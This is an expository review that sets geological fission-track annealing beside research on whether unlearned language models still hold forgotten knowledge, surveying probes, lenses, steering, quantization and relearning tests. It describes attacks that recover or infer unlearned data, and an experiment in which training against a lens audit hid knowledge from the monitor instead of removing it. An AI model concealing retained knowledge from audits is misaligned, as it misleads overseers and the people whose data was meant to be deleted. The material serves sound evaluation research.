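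Analysts also skip tracks whose ends look incompletely etched. In Ketcham and Tamer's model, after 20 seconds of etching, analysts measure an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the unheated tracks that the acid has reached, but 65 per cent of those heated at 280 °C. The proportions of different tracks in the measured set can therefore differ from those in the crystal.

Electron microscopes can show the damage itself. *Thermal annealing of unetched fission tracks in apatite* describes an experiment on tracks made by xenon ions, which narrow from 8.9 nanometres across to about 1.5 at the end. When the researchers heated the crystal, the narrow parts healed fastest. This explains why etched tracks lose length quickly at first, and it supports the tapering shape that Carlson had assumed without direct evidence. At close to atomic scale, tracks are less continuous than they look after etching. *Transmission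 electron microscopic investigation of fission tracks in fluorapatite* describes them as segments of damage separated by undamaged gaps. However, the electron beam can also heal tracks, which complicates these observations.

X-ray scattering avoids that problem and can detect changes of about 0.1 nanometres in a track's radius. Afra, Lang and colleagues (2011) used it in *Annealing kinetics of latent particle tracks in Durango apatite* to measure tracks they had made by firing gold ions through thin slices of crystal. They heated one slice for 30 minutes at a time, at increasing temperatures. The tracks narrowed slightly up to 300 °C and faster above that. After the 400 °C step, the tracks were still there and largely unbroken. After 500 °C, the team detected no remains with either X-rays or an electron microscope.

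For ordinary fission tracks, the Durango equation gives a reduced length below 0.3 after half an hour at 400 °C. The shortest that experimenters had reliably recorded was 0.41, so an optical microscope would probably show little or nothing. Damage may therefore outlast the tracks that acid can reveal. The comparison is indirect, because the gold ions had far more energy than fission fragments and left wider tracks, and because Afra and colleagues did not etch the heated crystal and check it under an optical microscope. At 500 °C, the damage disappeared even from measurements that don't rely on acid.

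### Were the Otway rocks once hotter?

The Otway temperatures are reliable only if the rocks are now as hot as they have ever been. Suppose a sample at 100 °C today has no old tracks, but was at 120 °C five million years ago. The earlier heat may have erased them, and a geologist who assumes 100 °C was enough would then underestimate the temperature needed to erase tracks.

Helium provides a separate check. Uranium and thorium produce it as they decay, and it escapes from apatite at lower temperatures than those that erase fission tracks. In the Otway wells, the helium age falls almost to zero by about 80 °C. *An empirical test of helium diffusion in apatite* (1999) reports that helium ages in the eastern part of the basin fit its accepted thermal history, but those in the west are much younger than predicted. The western rocks therefore seem to have been hotter recently than geologists had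 thought. *Evaluating thermal history models for the Otway Basin, southeastern Australia* (2002) reached the same conclusion with new samples, including some from wells that geologists had thought were at their maximum temperature.

*A re-evaluation of geological timescale benchmarks and temperature sensitivity of fission-track annealing* (Luijendijk and Andriessen, 2016) adds evidence of folding and erosion in the basin within roughly the last ten million years. When their model includes the erosion of several hundred metres of rock, the Otway tracks disagree with current annealing equations but agree with boreholes in South Texas. In the Texas boreholes, the lowest temperature at which any grain had lost all its tracks was 128 °C. Ketcham, Donelick and Carlson had been unable to explain why the Texas and Otway data differed by some 15 to 20 °C. Luijendijk and Andriessen conclude that current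 equations place annealing about 20 °C too low.

On the other side, *Elevated Mid-Cretaceous Palaeotemperatures in the Western Otway Basin* (1997) found that much of the western basin is at its maximum temperature now, using fission tracks and the reflectance of plant remains, which rises with heating. But fission tracks can't settle the matter alone if the equation used to interpret them was tested against Otway wells. *AFTSolve* has this weakness, since its developers chose their equation partly because it reproduced the Otway results. An error in the wells' assumed thermal histories would therefore affect the thermal histories inferred for rocks elsewhere. It would move the partial annealing zone to higher temperatures, but tracks would still shorten gradually across the zone and disappear above it.

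Jonckheere and colleagues tested their new equation on a different borehole, the deep Kontinentale Tiefbohrung research well in Germany, using a cooling history that other evidence had already constrained. The predicted ages matched the measured ones at almost every depth, but the predicted tracks were too long. The researchers suggest that measurement differences and slow shortening at low temperatures may explain part of the gap, and they call for geologists to agree on a set of reliable test sites.

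## Outputs and internal states of unlearned models

Geologists measure fission tracks as they find them. The closest equivalent in machine learning is studying an unlearned model's answers or activations without training it further.

### Asking for the same fact in another way

A model that no longer states a fact when asked directly may still use it to answer other questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six kinds of indirect question. Suppose the fact to forget is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. One indirect question asks on which continent he held citizenship. The model must use the fact to answer, although neither the question nor the answer mentions France. Other questions refer to someone by an alias, ask what several people have in common, or require the model to rule out alternatives, apply a general rule or reason backwards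 from a false consequence.

One study applied six unlearning methods to three language models and measured the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO cut accuracy by 72 per cent on direct questions but by only 27 per cent on questions that need backward reasoning. Gradient ascent cut it by 72 per cent on direct questions and 89 per cent on backward-reasoning questions, but by only 33 per cent on questions about ruling out alternatives. A method that shifts the model's attention away from key words raised accuracy on one kind of indirect question by 55 per cent.

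Direct questions alone can therefore overstate forgetting. But a model may answer some indirect questions correctly without using the forgotten fact, because "Europe" is easier to guess than "France" and ruling out alternatives narrows the choice. Qian and colleagues compared each unlearned model with the original. Comparing it with a reference model would have shown how often guessing succeeds.

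Guessing is less likely to explain the answers that came back when they rounded the unlearned models' weights to fewer digits, as developers often do to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning may change a weight by less than one rounding step, and rounding then cancels the change. On Llama-3.1-8B, rounding restored 86 per cent of the direct answers that gradient ascent had removed. It restored only 4 per cent after PALU, a method that makes the model uncertain about an answer's first few tokens. Rounding adds no information about the facts, so the weights must still have held most of the answers that came back after gradient ascent.

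Testers usually look only at the answer a model ranks highest. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) also sampled answers at random and estimated how often at least one of 64 would be right. On the TOFU questions about invented authors, a model's ordinary answers after NPO were right 19 per cent of the time, and at least one of 64 sampled answers was right 76 per cent of the time. The original model's figures were 27 and 84 per cent. After RMU, the figure for 64 samples was 97 per cent, higher than the original model's. RMU can hardly have added knowledge of the authors, so this measure probably also counts lucky guesses from a model whose answers vary widely.

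The language of the question matters too. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model about the authors TOFU describes in one language, trained it in one of the five languages to prefer "I don't know" to the true answers about two of those authors, and then asked about those two in all five. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned the facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions. Unlearning in English cut that score by 90 points, in German by 17, and in Chinese by 7.

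Unlearning in the wrong language thus left most of the knowledge retrievable. The experiment is less informative about the opposite case, in which a model unlearns a fact in the language it learned it in and is then questioned in another, because the models scored only 4 to 16 on such cross-language questions even before unlearning.

Those low scores partly reflect difficulty expressing the answer. When Xiang and colleagues asked the English-taught model questions in German but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently find the fact from a German question but not state it in German. This may also explain why unlearning in English cut the Turkish-taught model's score in Turkish by 55 points, although that model had scored only 11 in English. The two languages seem to share an internal route to the fact, so damaging it affects both.

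### Detecting unlearning from ordinary answers

Unlearning can also be detectable when a model answers questions unrelated to the forgotten subject. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell original models from unlearned ones. They used RMU or NPO to remove the dangerous knowledge tested by WMDP questions, then gave the original and unlearned models the same prompts, some from WMDP and others from MMLU, a set of general exam questions. The classifier received either the text of the answers or the activations from which the model computes its final token scores.

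Detection accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on new prompts unrelated to the forgotten knowledge, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Detection was easier in larger models, and activations gave a clearer signal than text. A classifier trained on one model's activations could also detect RMU in others. To find the source of the signal, Chen and colleagues looked for the main directions in which activations vary. In Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, NPO visibly shifted the final layer's activations along the leading direction, even for unrelated prompts. RMU produced a similar shift in an earlier layer, but not in the final one.

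The classifier detects that a model has undergone unlearning, but it does not recover any of the removed knowledge. Its training examples were original and unlearned models, not reference models, so its accuracy does not show how much of the difference comes from the forgotten data and how much from side effects of the extra training.

Detection can still help an attacker by showing which models are worth attacking. Chen and colleagues found that statistics of a model's output can also indicate whether a particular question belongs to the forget set. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an attacker may be able to infer what someone wanted a model to forget even if no question retrieves the information. That inference could itself breach the privacy of a person who asked a company to delete their data.

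### Image classifiers that keep their features

Researchers often look for the knowledge itself with probes, which are trained to predict a fact from a model's activations. If a probe predicts the unlearned fact on examples outside its training data, the activations carry information about it. But the probe may have learned much of the task from its training examples, and the model may not use the information the probe finds. Researchers can estimate how often probes give misleading results by testing them on models whose content is known.

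Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so a reference model is available. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget whole classes of image, such as aeroplanes. Most of a classifier's layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer turns the features into a score for each class. Gao and colleagues froze the features and trained a new final layer, or probe, on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy on the forgotten classes for three standard image collections.

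| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, three classes | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Retrained without the forgotten classes | 77 | 67 | 85 | 30 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92 | 90 | 79 | 58 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term | 67 | 74 | 67 | 55 |

With their own final layers, the unlearned models in the table classified at most 1 per cent of the forgotten images correctly. A probe on one unlearned model recognised aeroplanes with 92 per cent accuracy, but a probe on a retrained model that had never been shown an aeroplane reached 77 per cent. Features learned from other images help in recognising aeroplanes, and the probe is itself trained on labelled aeroplanes. Only the excess over the retrained model could reflect knowledge left from the original training. That excess is 15 points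 for random labels on one CIFAR-10 class and 27 points on Tiny-ImageNet, and there is none on one CIFAR-100 class.

The features survive because a model can forget a class by changing the final layer alone. In a thoroughly trained classifier, images of class $k$ have nearly identical features, clustered around a mean $\mu_k$. The final layer holds a list of weights $w_k$ for each class, and $w_k$ points in the same direction as $\mu_k$, so images of the class get a high score. Gao and colleagues proved that if the features stay fixed, the best solution under gradient ascent is

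$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The weights for the forgotten class now point the opposite way, and its own images match them as poorly as possible. In the trained models, too, the weights and means stayed aligned for the retained classes but not for the forgotten one.

As a check, the researchers applied the unlearning methods to the final layer only. With random labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and was 93 per cent on the others, as good as after unlearning the whole network. This model's features are identical to the original's, so a model can pass the usual output test with its features unchanged.

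Gao and colleagues then removed the shortcut by forcing each class's weights to equal its mean. Under this constraint, a model unlearned with random labels still classified 81 per cent of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images correctly, which suggests that the method had relied heavily on misaligning the final layer. Another method, which trains on noise designed to damage the forgotten class and then repairs the rest, did much better under the same constraint. The model's own accuracy on the forgotten class was 13 per cent. A new probe reached 31 per cent, compared with 77 for the retrained model, and a shortfall that large is itself a trace of unlearning.

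A single retrained model is a rough standard for comparison because training is partly random. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026, *Erased, but Not Gone*) trained ten models without the forgotten class and compared unlearned models with all of them, using a similarity score that is 1 when two networks arrange a set of images in the same way. For the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, another retrained model scored 0.80 on average against the ten, and the original model scored 0.58. Models from three unlearning methods that reduced accuracy on the class to zero scored 0.60, 0.52 and 0.09.

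So at least two of these methods left the model less like a retrained one than it had been before unlearning. But a score of 0.09 looks more like a sign of damage than of surviving knowledge. Distance from the reference is enough to establish that there is a trace, but not to determine much about what it contains. Yong and colleagues report that the mismatched models also relearned the class faster, which is more direct evidence that some capability remained.

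### Decoders trained on hidden states

A language model's answer is a sequence of words, so a probe that chooses among a few classes may miss much of what the activations contain. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore trained decoders that write out whole answers. Each decoder starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer and reads the activations at one layer. They trained each decoder on four fifths of the forget set and tested it on the remaining fifth.

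They first showed mathematically that a model's activations can contain information that its output does not reveal. A model computes token probabilities using only the differences between token scores, so a shift in the activations that adds the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Information stored along that direction remains in the activations but has no effect on the output. The proof shows that information can be hidden this way, but experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning methods actually do so.

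The team tested models on TOFU, on news articles and on biological questions from WMDP. In one example, the model had to give the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder at layer 28, a few layers before the end, produced 2005. Across the three benchmarks, decoders usually recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. They also recovered a good deal after RMU, which had looked robust when Li and colleagues tested it with a simpler probe.

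Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original but not with a reference model that had never learned the facts, so their results don't show how well the same decoders would do on one. The image experiments show that they may do quite well. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so unless the split keeps each author's questions together, the decoder can learn about an author from some questions and use that to answer others. Even when the decoder succeeds, the model may not be able to produce the answer itself. An attacker using this method would also need most of the forget set to begin with.

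### Reading layers with a lens

A lens reads activations without training anything on the forgotten facts. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there.

The weakness of the logit lens is that an earlier layer may not encode words in the same way as the last one. The layers in between transform the activations, and unlearning may have changed the encoding without removing the knowledge. The Jacobian lens corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here give the change in each activation at a later layer when an activation at an earlier layer changes slightly. Let $h_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and $h_T$ those at a chosen later layer.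 The lens averages the derivatives over ordinary text and uses the result to carry the early activations forward:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad z_\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before $W_U$, and $z_\ell$ contains the token scores. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, the correction is only approximate for any one sentence.

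Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, used the Jacobian lens to audit 398 publicly released models. Other researchers had taught each model about the TOFU authors, then used one of eight methods to make it unlearn 20 of those authors. Each audit question pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. The audit checked whether any part of the name appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of a range of middle and late layers. It counted only questions for which the unlearned model did not state the name in its answer, since ordinary tests already catch the others.

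If $A$ is the share of these questions on which the name appears, the score of an unlearned model is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as in the original model, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in a model that never learned about the author. The reduced length of a fission track is also a ratio to the starting state, but it is zero only when there is no track. A model can score 0 here even if the name sometimes turns up by chance.

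| Method | What the training does | Models above the reference | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | makes the true answer less likely, with a push that fades | 46% | 0.00 |
| IdkDPO | favours "I don't know" over the true answer | 87% | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 85% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | applies a simplified form of NPO | 98% | 0.62 |
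| AltPO | favours an alternative answer over the true one | 85% | 0.75 |
| RMU | redirects activations at one layer | 83% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | copies the model's own outputs with adjusted token scores | 100% | 0.88 |
| IdkNLL | imitates "I don't know" answers | 100% | 1.00 |
| All 398 models | | 85% | 0.69 |

The excess over the reference was statistically significant for 73 per cent of the models after a correction for the number of tests. The median of 1.00 for IdkNLL makes sense, since that method never acts directly against the true answer. The median for NPO was 0.00, but an NPO model can evidently bear clear traces of the procedure even when the forgotten name is no easier to read than in the reference. Kaleem could identify an NPO model from its extremely low answer probabilities, and Chen and colleagues could do so from replies to unrelated questions.

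Each row of the table also combines models trained with different settings, so the table does not rank the methods at equal strength. For example, the median for RMU is 0.88, but some RMU models score about 0.05.

Song and colleagues checked that the lens was responding to the forgotten authors. They found no signal for similar authors that the models had never seen, and a weaker signal for matched decoy names than for the forgotten authors. The signal stayed stable when they recalculated the lens on the unlearned models. Models with higher lens scores also tended to have shallower deletion according to the Unlearning Depth Score, with a rank correlation of −0.72. That score does not use a lens. It relies on activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see how the answers change.

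### Does the reading predict recovery?

A readable signal matters more if it predicts whether the knowledge will return. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a selection of the unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the reference model the same training for comparison. They then correlated the lens scores from before this training with how much knowledge returned. They used rank correlations, so a value of 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly.

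The correlation with the extent of recovery, beyond what the reference model gained, was +0.35, and +0.33 after controlling for each model's results on standard tests of forgetting and usefulness. Among models unlearned by the same method it was +0.45, so differences between methods alone do not explain the result. When the researchers used the lens to look for words from the answers as well as the name, that figure rose to +0.71. The correlation with the number of training steps needed for recovery was −0.70, so higher-scoring models tended to recover sooner.

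These predictions are useful for a large and varied collection of models, but they are weaker for models that have passed a standard test of forgetting, the ones a developer would most want predictions for. Among those models, the correlation with the extent of recovery was only +0.18.

The lens also failed to predict which facts would return. The measure is the probability that a fact that later returns scores higher than one that does not, so 0.5 is chance. The test the researchers had specified in advance reached 0.504. Looking for answer words with the lens reached 0.555, barely better than the simpler logit lens at 0.548. The probability that the unlearned model gave to the true answer did slightly better, at 0.582, but none of these is good enough to certify that a given person's data is gone.

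Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a retrieval route that many facts share. Training on a few authors would reopen the route for all of them, and the details of that training would determine which facts came back. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

### Training a model to pass the audit

If a high score signals a risk of recovery, a developer might try to lower it through training. Song and colleagues added a penalty for accessibility to the unlearning objective and repeated the training with three random seeds. At the strongest penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55. The Unlearning Depth Score barely changed, rising from 0.75 to 0.76, and the share of forgotten answers that returned after further training rose from 28 to 39 per cent. The researchers conclude that the penalty had trained the model in a way that hid the knowledge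 from the lens instead of deleting it.

Some models in the public collection had low scores without any such penalty, and these were much harder to reverse. The GradDiff and RMU models with the deepest deletion scored 0.09 and 0.05, and no more than 3 per cent of their forgotten answers returned. With shallow deletion, 80 per cent of the answers returned for GradDiff and 70 per cent for RMU. A low score is therefore informative if nobody trained the model to have one. However, the penalty experiment was small and changed the score only modestly, so it is better evidence against trusting an optimised score than for any particular account of how the hiding works.

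Reisizadeh and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a similar idea. Their method, PARS, trains decoders at several layers to extract the forgotten text while training the model to defeat them. On news articles, PARS scored 27 for reproducing forgotten text after relearning, compared with 40 for the best other method they tested. On TOFU, though, it only tied with plain NPO after relearning. The results may differ from Song and colleagues' because PARS keeps adapting its decoders as the model changes, so changing how the model encodes the knowledge is less likely to defeat them. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two penalties on the same models.

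### Steering an unlearned model back

Probes and lenses don't show whether the model can still use the information they detect. Researchers can test this by steering the model, which means changing its activations, but not its weights, while it is answering, and checking whether it gives the forgotten answer.

Xiang and colleagues had noticed that unlearning left the early and middle layers much as they were and mainly changed the later ones. They suspected that it added a general "do not answer" shift to the activations. To isolate the shift, they went back to the model before unlearning and made a second unlearned version of it, which forgot different authors. The average difference between the activations of these two models on questions about those other authors gave a direction $g$ at each layer. They then subtracted this direction from the activations $h$ of the first unlearned model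 at three consecutive layers:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\|h\|\,g.$$

Here $\|h\|$ is the size of the activations, $g$ has length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the language.

Steering recovered about 50 per cent of the lost performance in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90 per cent in Gemma2-9B. A direction calculated from English questions also helped in the other four languages. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. Gradient ascent and NPO produced similar patterns to the "I don't know" training.

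Recovering answers this way is stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than a successful probe. The direction came from questions about other authors, so it could not supply the missing facts, and the model's later layers produced the answers. Unlearning had suppressed the knowledge behind the recovered answers without removing it. The answers that were not recovered are harder to interpret, because a better direction might have recovered some of them.

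The percentages are close to a worst case. Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the push and the number of layers that worked best on the forgotten facts themselves. Calculating the direction also required the model from before unlearning, and an attacker who had that model could get the facts from it directly. The experiment involved only two forgotten authors at a time, whom the model had learned about in a short final round of training. Knowledge acquired from many documents during a model's main training may respond differently to both unlearning and steering.

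## Relearning tests on language models

Questions and probes can show that an unlearned model still holds a fact, but failing to elicit it proves little, because a different question might succeed. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording a question, or showing the model five solved examples first, could raise accuracy on forgotten material more than tenfold. A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little more before questioning it again. Training can alter any part of the network, so it can undo kinds of suppression that no prompt can bypass.

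Retraining a model to test for leftover knowledge can also teach it the answers. If a tester trains a model on the sentence "the World Health Organization dates from 1948" and then asks for the year, a correct answer doesn't show whether the weights held that fact before. Some early testers tried to avoid this problem by counting how few training steps a model needed to answer correctly, but that number is hard to interpret without a reference model.

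### Training on some forgotten facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that keeps the answers out of the training data. They start by defining removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, treated as random because it could have been either year. Let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

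$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. In words, if the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

A choice between two equally likely years carries one bit of information. If someone with access to the weights can pick the right year 90 per cent of the time, the weights must hold at least 0.53 bits about it. But even if every attempt to extract the year fails, that does not show that the weights hold nothing about it, because they may hold it in a form that nobody knows how to extract.

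The definition also rules out forgetting that makes the right answer conspicuously unlikely. Suppose the right answer is 1948, and unlearning makes it far less likely than 1949. The model no longer answers correctly, but anyone who knows how it was unlearned can pick out the year with the suspiciously low probability. The tiny probabilities that Kaleem measured after NPO could reveal answers in the same way.

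Nobody can calculate $I$ for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger look for remaining information by trying to recover it. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They then train the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Training on $T$ can reverse a general tendency not to answer, but it should not supply the answers in $V$. If the model gives those answers after training, its weights must still have held them.

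Three of their four datasets cover things models learn in their main training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions from MMLU grouped into unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions filtered to remove near-duplicates and tests of skill. The fourth has random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first taught the model. Each dataset had 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. The researchers used plain sentences for unlearning but four-option questions for retraining and testing, since a method should remove a fact in every format.

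They measure the result with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format may help it too. Suppose it then scores 80 per cent on $V$. Unlearning cuts a copy's score to 30 per cent, and training on $T$ raises it to 72. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90 per cent. A model with no knowledge would score about 25 per cent by guessing, which would count as a recovery rate of 31 per cent. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the copy has recovered 47 of 55 points, or 85 per cent.

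### What came back

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained tasks fell by no more than 5 per cent. For knowledge from the main training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method, so most of the information had remained in the weights after unlearning.

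Sampling error on each accuracy is at most about 5.5 percentage points. The researchers also tried several learning rates and stages of training and reported the highest accuracy on $V$. An attacker who did not know the answers in $V$ could not choose that way, so the figures slightly overstate recovery, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

The 5 per cent limit could have kept the methods from removing the target facts, so Deeb and Roger repeated the experiment with permitted losses of 10, 30 and 100 per cent. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. On the dataset of years, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained tasks fell to 25 per cent, and training on $T$ still brought accuracy on the forgotten events back to a high level. A model can therefore lose much of its general ability before it loses the targeted facts. Even when they dropped the retain term from the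 objective, retraining often restored the forgotten answers.

The results for the invented birthdays were different. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random wrong answers had rates below 35 per cent. Since the original model cannot score above 100 per cent, these two unlearned models must have scored below 35 per cent on $V$. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2 per cent after the same training, so the two methods may have removed most of the information.

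Deeb and Roger nearly missed this result. In the first version of their dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information. A reviewer's question led them to find the duplicates, and the outcome reversed when they replaced them. They suspect that a short final round of training makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to undo. If so, tests on facts taught this way, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, could make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from a model's main training. However, they have only one such dataset.

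Training on $T$ might also fail because a model hides each fact separately, so that uncovering one does not help uncover the others. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew was hiding facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, while requiring it to keep the others. The first half therefore still held all the birthdays. After unlearning, accuracy was 35 per cent on the forgotten birthdays and 82 per cent on the rest. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten ones to 83 per cent.

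So the test can uncover fairly selective hiding, but Deeb and Roger expect it to miss information if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network. The test also requires independent facts, and a skill such as programming does not divide into such facts.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Retraining can also help show how unlearning fails as it gets stronger. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sort the outcomes by two properties. Forgetting is reversible if relearning restores performance on the forget set almost to its original level, and catastrophic if performance on the retain set also collapses. The ideal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, in which only the target is permanently lost.

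The table shows these outcomes for Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, when the researchers made it forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set.

| Unlearning | Relearning data | Forget set: unlearned, then relearned | Retain set: unlearned, then relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term, one request, gentle | forget set | 71.0, then about 77 | 58.5, then about 65 |
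| Gradient ascent, 100 requests in a row, gentle | forget set | 16.8, then 80.8 | 14.4, then 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests in a row, learning rate ten times higher | forget set | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 |
| Gradient difference on selected weights only, 50 requests | half the retain set | 37.8, then 46.9 | 55.9, then 58.3 |

In the first three rows, Xu and colleagues relearned on the forget set itself, which is a careless way to run the test. The score of 80.8, which is higher than the original model's, may partly reflect one more pass over the same text. The retain-set accuracy in the second row is better evidence, because it rose from 14.4 to 65.2 although the relearning data contained none of that material. Brief training on other documents could hardly have taught the model this material from scratch, so most of the ability must have survived even though it appeared to be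 completely lost.

The third row shows that forgetting can be permanent, but the model also lost all its other abilities. Scores after unlearning are very low in both the second and third rows, so activations distinguish the two runs better. Xu and colleagues measured how far the activations had moved along their two main directions, averaged over the layers. On the forget set, this distance was about 10 in the run that recovered and 133 in the one that did not.

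The last row comes closest to the ideal, and the researchers call it "seemingly" irreversible. The method changed only the weights that mattered most for the forget set. Relearning on half the retain set recovered 9 of the 41 lost points, and in a stronger version, relearning on unrelated data recovered 4 of 51. But the researchers did not test relearning on the forget set here, and in their main experiments as little as a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. The activations had moved by 11.8, about as far as in a gradient-ascent run that recovered completely after relearning on the forget set. The weaker relearning data may therefore explain much of the difference in recovery.

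### Recovery from harmless data

Forgotten knowledge can return even when a developer fine-tunes a model on text that looks unrelated to it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity of topic matters less to this recovery than a benchmark called BLUR had suggested. BLUR's on-topic datasets were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. With an equal number of steps, and the best score at any step used for each dataset, most of the on-topic advantage disappeared. In one case, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much of a model's unlearned knowledge of Harry Potter as passages about the character did.

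They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To measure it, they counted the single-character changes $d$ needed to turn one string into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

"Born in Paris" and "born in Parma" differ in two of 13 characters, so their similarity is 0.85.

The main experiment used a Llama 2 model that had unlearned ten TOFU authors. Each target question gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions that asked for full names in the same wording as the target questions, but about authors the model had not unlearned. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

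The questions with the same wording restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the forgotten authors did, whether the model had unlearned them by gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, the questions with the same wording restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none. This is surprising because only the questions about the forgotten authors contain the names. The scoring also required the exact full name, which a model was unlikely to produce by chance.

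To find out why, Yoon and colleagues separated the stock phrasing of an answer ("The full name of the author is ...") from the name itself. Unlearning had raised the loss more on the stock phrasing than on the name. In effect, the model had mainly lost the ability to produce the words leading up to the name, so any training that restored those words also allowed it to produce the name.

They tested this explanation by paraphrasing the target questions in many ways before unlearning. Gradient ascent then suppressed names and phrasing about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning, the same relearning data did not restore any names. The effect is probably largest in datasets like TOFU, where the questions are uniform. Stock phrasing may matter less for knowledge that a model learned from thousands of differently worded documents.

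### Rounding the weights

Qian and colleagues showed that knowledge can also return without further training, because rounding a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store can bring it back. Four bits, for example, allow only 16 values, so many nearby weights end up the same.

Suppose the stored values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning changes one weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and another from 0.73 to 0.76. The first weight rounds to 0.4, as it would have without unlearning. The second rounds to 0.8 instead of 0.7, so a change of 0.03 has grown to 0.1. A small change survives rounding only if it crosses the midpoint between two stored values, which at this spacing happens about one time in five for a change of 0.02. Rounding therefore erases most of the small changes and enlarges a few, which breaks up the pattern that kept the knowledge hidden.

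Rounding adds no facts, so it avoids the main weakness of relearning. But a failure to recover knowledge by rounding is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Xu and colleagues found that rounding, jailbreaks and worked examples all failed on models whose general ability had collapsed, even where relearning restored those models. The low recovery that Qian and colleagues saw after PALU could therefore mean that the knowledge remains but rounding cannot reach it. An unlearning method that makes larger changes to the weights will also resist rounding, whether or not it removes more knowledge.

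### Whether the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests put new information into the model. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have encountered. The questions presumably share patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the fact. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that forgotten knowledge had returned.

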